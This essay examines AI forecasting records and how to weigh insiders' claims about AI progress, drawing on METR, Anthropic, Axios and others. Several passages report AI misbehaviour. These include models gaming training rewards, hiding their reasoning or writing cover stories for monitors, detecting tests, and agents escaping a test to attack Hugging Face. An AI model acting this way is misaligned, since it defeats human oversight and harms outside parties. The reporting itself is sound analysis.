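Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts and his own with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026; most others lower | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; the average was well below that | 53% by end of 2025 |
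| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected AI scores on FrontierMath to reach 97% in 2030. He thinks he went wrong by often forecasting a rate between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, and by misjudging how benchmark scores grow. On a log curve, the step from 2% to 4% is as big as the step from 10% to 20%.

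People at METR made bolder forecasts. In late 2025, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was 2 hours 42 minutes. An employee named Nikola polled colleagues on what the longest measured horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. One reader reacted with "This would be way above-trend??" A few months later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

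The poll is weak evidence that insiders know more. Twelve people answered one question and ten answered the other. The deadline is the end of 2026, so nobody can score the forecasts yet. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would still report a comparable number by then, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours. That was a useful warning, since the interval for Opus 4.6 turned out to be very wide.

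Nor did working at METR protect Cotra, who joined its staff. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written weeks later, she called this much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Her mistake was in the choice of trend. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the doubling time she picked makes an enormous difference after a year:

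- doubling every 212 days, the 2019–2025 average: about 16 hours
- doubling every 118 days, the rate since 2024: about 43 hours
- doubling every 3.5 months, the rate in 2025 alone: about 54 hours

She had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and concluded that the latest year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

### Mathematics

The largest recent forecasting error was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading venues, that about 10% replied, and that the analysis covered 1,580 of them. Staff at frontier laboratories were probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less and less at those venues.

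According to Todd, the survey's median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of these seven problems. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not fully validated the proof, and doing so may take years.

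Even if it fails, 2054 looks far too late for open problems in general. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes several earlier results, including one in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. One leading mathematician considered the conjecture arguably the best-known problem in its subfield.

Almost everyone else underestimated AI here as well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had doubted that a model that could answer hard questions with known solutions would also produce new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the progress, in a forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary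 Marcus called "pure fantasy".

A few people overestimated how fast AI would progress. jessicata lists Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

### Were the company leaders nearly right?

Todd ranks groups of forecasters by how well they predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it. His rule is that whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

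The ranking rests partly on forecasts whose deadline had not arrived. Todd was writing in October about predictions for the end of December. The forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was already clearly too low, but forecasts that were too high couldn't be identified until the deadline. A tally made before then therefore picks up the underestimates first. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of 2026, may yet prove too optimistic. This bias can't explain everything, because scores on LiveCodeBench Pro reached more than double his forecast a year early.

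The results are also less independent than they look. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all rose because general progress sped up after 2024, so a forecaster would get all three right or all three wrong depending on whether they guessed that change.

The choice of items matters at least as much. Forecasting organisations pick benchmarks that current models still fail, because a saturated one would teach them nothing, and these are the tests with the most room to rise. The anonymous website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) chose differently. It tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, and by September 2026 only one of the five settled ones had come true, an Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were:

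- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Amodei's 90% of code
- Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce that year

Even in a random sample, one success in five would be consistent with a true success rate from about 1% to 72%, and a sample of the "loudest" is far from random. jessicata also found that most evaluated predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, and warned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to be those who expect the most from it. Todd's account and this one can both be accurate, because a panel asked about benchmark scores answers a different question from an executive talking about jobs.

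Amodei's remark about code fits Todd's rule only if he meant Anthropic's own code, and even that took 14 to 18 months. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted more accurately in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February, but only at a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon had just reached three hours in April.

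Musk's forecasts are harder to fit to the rule of tripling time limits. In 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which jessicata judged mostly false. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Tripling his time limits would excuse almost any miss, and a rule that allows for repeated misses gives a forecaster little help.

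### Benchmarks and the wider world

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says it has had none. People who expected drastic change were wrong, including one commentator on jessicata's list who predicted in 2025 that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

One explanation is that benchmarks leave out much of what makes work hard. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are clean, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. Performance also differs between fields. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. It put one model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.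 METR also pointed to an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming jobs in which the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, and nobody seems to know why.

Revenue growth suggests that AI is useful for more than passing tests, since customers would presumably not otherwise have increased their spending nearly fivefold in a year. But they may also be paying for what they hope AI will soon do. Revenue can also grow enormously without showing up in national statistics, because even $100 billion a year is small next to the American economy. So far, a forecaster could have correctly predicted very fast growth in both test scores and sales along with little change in employment.

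### What a forecaster can correct for

The record supports a few rough adjustments.

| Who is speaking | About what | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | AI benchmarks | Move the forecast up, at least to the last year's trend |
| AI researchers in broad surveys | Narrow tasks | A modest move earlier; much more for mathematics |
| Company leaders | A specific technical ability | Multiply the time they give by one to three |
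| Company leaders | Jobs, or AI "smarter than any human" | No reliable multiplier; treat the date as missing |
| Almost anyone | AI companies' revenue | Expect a forecast based on cautious growth rates to be too low |
| Almost anyone | GDP and employment | None so far; most forecasts of little change were right |

If the head of a laboratory says in November 2026 that its models will be able to do a task within a year, the third row gives a range of November 2027 to November 2029 for that ability. The last two rows cover when customers will use it. A careful forecaster would also leave some probability after 2029, since the rule comes from 18 months of data and no three-year claim made in that period has reached its deadline.

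Those 18 months were also unusual because they fell almost entirely within the faster trend that began in 2024, which favoured anyone who expected rapid progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the pace will probably drop again in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster pace to laboratories moving computing power into reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and argues that they cannot keep raising its share once it takes up much of the budget. If the pace did drop, superforecasters' predictions would look better and company leaders' would look worse. By February 2026, however, Cotra could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out fully automated AI research within the year, though she gave it only about a 10% chance. If automation does speed up research, even the leaders' dates could turn out too late.

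Forecasters also learn. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. The corrections for these groups come mostly from forecasts made in 2025 or earlier, so applying them in full to forecasts made after these changes may correct for errors the forecasters have already fixed.

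## Judging the source: access, motives and selection

Track records describe groups, but a forecaster usually has to judge one statement by one person. Four questions help:

- What could this person have seen?
- What do they gain or lose by speaking?
- Would they have said it anyway, even if it weren't true?
- How did the statement reach the public?

Access differs a lot among the people newspapers call insiders. An engineer who trains new models sees results that a colleague in sales may never see, and someone who left in 2024 has little first-hand knowledge of the models of 2026. What insiders see can also be less dramatic than outsiders imagine. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company called it a noticeable improvement for many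 internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the previous one, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

The same goes for computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, worked out that one research run at Anthropic produced 31 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) in about 36 hours. That is roughly ten times what a subscriber paying $200 a month could get in the same period. The gap is much smaller than Wildeford's guess of 10,000 to one, although a laboratory has many such runs going at once.

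The route by which news reaches the public matters because somebody usually chose it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mentions that OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it was slowing the release of its Astra model, so the company picked both the moment and the outlet.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most statements about AI's future require no sacrifice from the speaker, and nobody can check them at the time. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows more than the listener but wants the listener to go further than the facts would justify, the listener can still learn something from cheap talk, though only in coarse terms. The more their interests differ, the less the listener learns.

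Suppose the speed of AI progress could be anywhere from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a company head wants the public to act as if it were 10 points faster than it is. In the simplest version of Crawford and Sobel's model, he can credibly convey only whether the speed is above or below 30. If he tried to be more precise, he would be tempted to exaggerate, and listeners would know it. With a bias of 1 point, he could credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of 25 points or more, listeners would learn nothing from him.

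In this example, "slow" narrows the truth to a range of 30 points, while "fast" narrows it only to a range of 70. Listeners therefore learn more when someone who wants progress to look fast admits that it is slow. Anthropic's remark about the smaller jump might deserve extra weight, but only if the company wanted to look fast that month. Crawford and Sobel's listener knows the direction of the speaker's bias, which is harder to know with AI companies because they are biased in both directions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models posed no unacceptable risk.

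Some actions are more informative than talk because they are harder for some people than for others. Michael Spence gave the classic account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see which applicants are able, but they can infer it from a degree, even one that teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to earn. If a degree were equally hard for everyone, employers could learn nothing about ability from it, however expensive it was. Likewise, a warning about AI is evidence of sincere belief if giving it would have been harder for someone who didn't believe it.

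### Leaving before the equity vests

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive phase of building a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said he was leaving the industry. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his equity would have started to vest after six.

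This comes close to a costly signal in Spence's sense, because giving up the money is a smaller sacrifice for someone who expects a catastrophe by the end of the decade and so has less use for it. A colleague who expected AI to go well and Anthropic to prosper would have had a strong reason to wait two more months.

Other explanations remain. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so he hadn't given up his whole stake in the industry, though attacking OpenAI could hardly help the value of that stake. His post drew more than 115 million views, which some people would value highly, but he couldn't have counted on that attention. He could also have waited to collect his Anthropic equity and then said the same thing. Leaving early gave him credibility, and he used it when he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Kokotajlo's case in 2024 links the financial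 risk more directly to speaking out. He refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

Coxon's complaint was narrower than much of the reaction to it. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps later. Some of his evidence was already public, such as the summer's cyber incidents, and some came from his work, where he said it was a daily fact that models detect when people are testing them.

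Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. An employee who says this about his own department isn't obviously doing marketing, although he risks little if his managers agree. Another researcher, Marks, said that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Fortune (2026). This is one person's impression of his colleagues, but if true, it would be interesting because senior staff usually see more. However, they also tend to have joined earlier, when working on advanced AI appealed mainly to people who already took it very seriously.

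### A petition, an essay and two dozen unnamed people

In 2026 some AI company employees attached public statements to a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that he had seen the pace of AI make it hard for society to keep up and put pressure on laboratories to cut corners. Signing by name can hurt an employee's job prospects, since future employers may read the statement, but the risk is much smaller when the employee's chief executive is asking for nearly the same thing.

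Amodei asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's post. He wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster" and pointed to models' growing ability to help build their successors. He proposed deeper access for independent evaluators, coordination between companies and international agreements, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. A slowdown that binds every company would hurt Anthropic far less than stopping alone, so Amodei risks little by asking for one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that companies overstate how much of this is a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, as the Czech technology site Smartmania reports.

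Letting evaluators into the company is a better signal, because a company whose claims were false would have more to fear from their visit. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are an example, though the signal would have been stronger if Anthropic had not kept control over which evidence METR could publish.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen sources, whose accounts Parekh summarises. The sources described models that cheat to earn rewards in training, and models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some of the sources wanted the companies to stop training new models.

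Anonymity lets sources describe things that could get them fired, and they gain no fame by exaggerating. But readers can't tell whether a source works on training or only knows about it secondhand, and a source who turns out to be wrong faces no public consequences. Two dozen people are also a small fraction of two companies with thousands of employees, and Axios did not say how many staff it meant by "many". Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* retold the same investigation, so they add no independent evidence.

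Both companies answered on the record. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic also noted that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is better evidence than either statement, because Anthropic lost time whether or not its rivals did the same.

Outsiders have particular reason to be careful with a company's account of its own safety. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that "we can't trust them completely" on this (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Based on the summer's incidents, he thought that the safety tests companies publish may not reflect how they use their models internally, sometimes with safeguards off. Both companies have acknowledged running their models without safeguards during the tests in which the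 models broke into other firms. Chan does not seem hostile to the laboratories, since OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder are among his co-authors on a recent paper.

### The marketing objection

Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the American housing crash of 2008, answered Amodei's essay the next day. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es ‘pura exageración y palabrería’* reports his argument that companies about to sell shares need hype, and that they create it by claiming to be so brilliant that they might be dangerous. He also argued that a slowdown would suit the established companies while competitors are catching up quickly, and would give them an excuse if their growth was about to slow for ordinary commercial reasons.

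The timing supports his case. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its share prospectus on 1 June 2026. The same month, it published a paper warning about recursive self-improvement, and Amodei called for binding regulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* covers this sequence. In October, Anthropic filed publicly for a Nasdaq listing. The investor Benjamin Graham wrote in 1949 that new share issues come with special salesmanship and call for special sales resistance. The Los Angeles Times' *How the coming AI-related IPOs could puncture the AI bubble* (2026) applied his warning to these offerings.

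The objection holds even if everyone is honest. Managers are likely to pay the most attention to true statements that also raise the company's value, and staff who own shares have a reason to find the exciting interpretation convincing. Similarly, an agreement to slow down could keep cheaper rivals out even if every signatory was frightened. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that antitrust law should not be used to let large AI companies coordinate in this way.

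Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the marketing story is plainly false. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) first cites experts without company ties. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, whose respondents were mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for helping to invent deep learning, have both turned to warning the public.

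His other main argument is that company leaders said these things before they had companies. A 62-page transcript from October 2013 records Amodei debating the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when he didn't work in the technology industry. On a podcast in 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped that organisations could cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* presents recognisably the same idea nine years later.

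This is strong evidence against the claim that Amodei invented his fears to sell shares. It doesn't show why he spoke so loudly in September, or whether his company would have published the essay if it had been bad for business. The experts Alexander lists as independent are less independent than he makes them sound. Hinton, for example, worked for Google until 2023. Most of the researchers invited to take the survey never answered it, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing to respond than the rest.

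The defence has a further drawback that Alexander doesn't discuss. If Amodei has been warning about superintelligence since 2013, he would probably have kept warning in 2026 whatever Anthropic's latest models could do. His long record makes him more believable, but it also makes his general warning less informative as news. The forecaster should look for what changed. In August, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models was necessary if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. A month later, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, but the shift towards urgency may reflect something he learned, and outsiders can partly check his claim that AI is increasingly helping to build AI.

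Burry attributes the hype to filing for a share offering, and he says OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is a cover for slowing growth. Because his explanation fits both choices, neither is evidence for it. He also says little about people such as Coxon, who warned after giving up the shares. And a warning can be profitable and still be true.

### Who joins, who stays and who talks

People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely than skeptics to apply to a laboratory that says it is building such AI. Laboratory staff would therefore expect faster progress than other researchers even if they never saw an unreleased model. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference to inside knowledge will overrate that knowledge.

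Only some researchers speak in public, which adds a further selection effect. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published them at frominside.ai. Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a number he considers absurdly high. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

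According to Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges that its interview sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety teams were overrepresented. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it had filmed. The only one of those 12 interviewees from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who had left the company. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

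Differences in willingness to talk can badly distort the picture, even if everyone interviewed tells the truth. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom expect disaster. If 30% of the worried researchers agree to an interview and 5% of the rest do, the interviewer will speak to 60 worried researchers and 40 others. The worried group would then make up 60% of the sample, though it is only 20% of the researchers.

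Selection can also work in the other direction. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks, and Coxon did leave. If the most frightened people keep resigning, those who remain will seem calmer, even though nothing has become safer. Employees may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs.

Finding researchers in other ways gives a more varied picture. The writer Jasmine Sun interviews laboratory researchers at length and off the record. Qureshi, introducing a conversation with her, lists motives that include real optimism, a belief that the technology is coming regardless, fear of ending up in a permanent underclass, and the hope of building a worthy successor to humanity. Several of these would lead someone to expect fast progress without being alarmed by it. A forecaster can't turn such interviews into percentages, but they are a useful check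 on the assumption that everyone in the laboratories thinks like the people in the videos.

### When colleagues repeat one another

Agreement among many insiders is weaker evidence if they got the opinion from each other. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the extreme case in 1992 and called it an informational cascade.

Suppose that progress is slow, and that each researcher's private evidence is right 70% of the time. The first researcher's evidence is wrong, so she tells her colleagues that progress is fast. The second researcher's evidence is also wrong, and she agrees. The third has evidence that progress is slow, but she has heard two people say otherwise, and she reasonably concludes that they are more likely to be right than she is. Everyone after her faces the same choice. The chance that the first two are both wrong is only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), but when it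 happens, a hundred people can agree that progress is fast because of those two mistakes.

A cascade depends on people hearing one another's conclusions without seeing the evidence. Laboratory staff often do see the evidence, so their agreement probably isn't a pure cascade, but they may all be reacting to the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A source told Axios that this started a broader shift in thinking inside the laboratories (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The attack is public knowledge, so a forecaster who changed her mind in July and then again for each frightened employee in the autumn would be counting some of the same evidence repeatedly. The commentator Andrew Curran says the people he knows changed their minds in June, before the attack, and attributes this to increasingly persistent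 models. If he is right, insiders were also responding to something less public, but this is only his impression.

The best-known worriers have overlapping histories as well. In 2017 Amodei and Paul Christiano made up all of OpenAI's safety team. Christiano later gave roughly even odds of "doom" soon after human-level AI, and Alexander counts him among those who left a company and kept warning. Kokotajlo is on Alexander's list, appears in the frominside.ai videos and co-wrote *AI 2027*, but he is still only one source. Coxon adds hearsay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. That may well be true, but if one of those executives later speaks up, they will be voicing a fear that Coxon already reported.

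The practical remedy is to ask each person what they saw firsthand and to count observations rather than people. Employers can help by collecting staff estimates before colleagues discuss them. Informal productivity polls on Slack may not do this.

### The same questions for sceptics

Burry trades on his opinions. In September he said that he had replaced his short positions with put options that pay off if prices fall, and he has publicly hoped for a market crash that would prevent the two share offerings. He has access to financial documents, not models. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Anthropic’s IPO Filing Changes Nothing* reports that when a reader asked whether better models had changed his mind, he replied that the technology is improving and "that has nothing to do with any short thesis". His bet is about debt, chips and spending, and he could profit from it even if AI progressed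 as fast as the laboratories say, so his scepticism is barely evidence about AI timelines.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, isn't worried about extinction. He runs a $3 billion AI company and has spent years arguing that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. His expertise is as deep as Hinton's, but he would gain if investors shared his view. However, he held it before he had the company. Alexander defends Amodei on the same grounds, and that defence should apply equally to LeCun.

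Executives who reject a slowdown have motives too. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta would find it harder to catch up under an agreement to slow down, and Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells chips to the companies racing to build AI.

After GPT-5 disappointed him in 2025, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist joined those who saw a bubble. He took the rush to sell shares as a sign that insiders sensed a peak. Burry instead thinks that insiders are exaggerating to sell shares. OpenAI's later decision to wait fits the columnist's explanation badly. Sceptics can also copy one another. One of Burry's readers complained that "everyone" had been predicting a plateau since 2024 or 2025 and that it never came.

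### Danger and dates

An insider can be frightened of AI and still think it is a long way off, though readers can easily mistake fear for a prediction that AI will come sooner. Over half the respondents to the AI Impacts survey took the risk of extinction seriously, yet the survey's median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054.

Researchers can become more afraid of AI for reasons unrelated to how fast it is advancing. They may learn that models hide their reasoning, lose trust in management, or decide that a safety method won't work. None of these makes a milestone arrive earlier, and it may arrive later if companies react by slowing down. A forecaster can therefore separate evidence about danger from evidence about speed.

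| Signal | About danger | About dates |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | He took the risk seriously enough to give up equity | A fear for "the end of the decade", with no measured rate of progress |
| Hubinger's reply | Over 10% within ten years; no plan for superintelligence | Such AI could exist within ten years |
| Axios' sources | Models cheat, hide their reasoning and are hard to contain | Stronger unreleased models exist, including one behind a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
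| Anthropic on Model 2 | Little | A noticeable gain, smaller than the one before |

Mathematicians are still arguing about what the model achieved on the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great unsolved problems in mathematics. The claim is more useful for dating AI progress than all the quotations about fear, because people outside the company can examine the proof.

Hubinger's number implies little about timing. AI can't kill everyone within ten years unless AI capable of doing so exists by then, so he must give its arrival at least a 10% chance. That minimum would rise to 50% if he thought such AI would kill everyone one time in five, but would stay at 10% if he thought it always would. Somebody who expects human-level AI in the 2040s could therefore agree with him about extinction without changing their forecast of when it will arrive.

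## Checking inside reports against measurement

Much of what laboratory staff tell outsiders is about their own work, such as how much AI helps them and how fast their models are improving. Honest people with good access can still misjudge this. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each task. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

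The slowdown is now out of date. The tools dated from early 2025, and people who know a project very well have less to gain from help than most. The misjudgement is still instructive, because these developers had no AI company to promote and had only just finished the work, yet they thought the tools had made them faster.

METR (2026) reported in a February update that when it repeated the exercise with newer tools, more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so a trial without them underestimates the speedup. Suppose half of all developers finish in half the time with AI and the other half save no time. The average saving would be 25% in a trial of everyone, but only 14% if 60% of the first group stayed away.

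METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results showed some evidence of a speedup. After talking to participants, METR thought AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data very weak evidence of how much more.

In a survey published that May, METR (2026) instead asked people how AI had changed the value of their work. They put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR discarded only 3% of respondents for anomalous answers, but consistent answers can still be inaccurate. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains. An early look at respondents' public output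 also suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

Anthropic has been asking its employees similar questions since at least August 2025. According to Shibu, it surveyed 132 engineers that month and interviewed 53 people, who said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their tasks, mainly the tedious ones.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey as evidence about the dangers of automated research, and METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's miscounted answer, small sample, coarse answer options and framing, citing its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated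 R&D" section* no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it still recommended a better survey and other indicators that would give earlier warning.

The self-reported gains then grew quickly. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity from its model Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this literally to mean that Anthropic would value having its AI as much as having staff who could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The author thought this very unlikely, and said that believing it would radically shorten his timelines. By October, users of the best internal model were reporting the roughly 12-fold gain that made headlines. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier, which implies an earlier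 figure of around six.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

At Anthropic, METR had much better evidence than polls. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. It published its findings on 5 November.

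According to the list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic went well beyond benchmark scores and gave METR data on headcount, algorithmic efficiency, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and which staff had contributed what to the models' progress, along with documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, under an agreed scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

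Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met often with METR, collected data for it and did some of the analysis. Outsiders could hardly have made sense of so much material without this help, but it meant that METR relied partly on the company it was assessing.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its record also suggests that it isn't prone to hype, which makes a speedup more believable when METR reports it. It ran the trial in which developers thought they were faster but weren't, and thezvi notes that its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration.

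### Two years of progress in one

The main public evidence is a trend line fitted to benchmark scores. Anthropic's capabilities index gives each model a single score, so METR could compare how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV reported METR's simpler summary, that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

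According to thezvi, the scores of the newer unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who looks only at the public models can still argue for a single jump, which could have a one-off cause, such as a decision to train a much larger model. Anthropic's own published estimates of the acceleration had also been rising. The system card (the technical document published with a new model) for Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times in September, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Outsiders cannot test those models, so they cannot check the data that matters most.

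The result also depends on the method. Lorica reports values from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Some of these results fall outside the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 because it covers only the uncertainty within one method.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Times the earlier pace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 | thezvi |
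| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Lorica |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 | Lorica |
| Overall judgement | about 2 | METR |

The last row is a judgement based on everything METR saw, including evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project came to think Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreement remained. They would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. The doubling was strange because research tends to need increasing effort for the same gain. Much of AI's past progress also came from computing power, so doubling the pace requires an enormous increase in another input.

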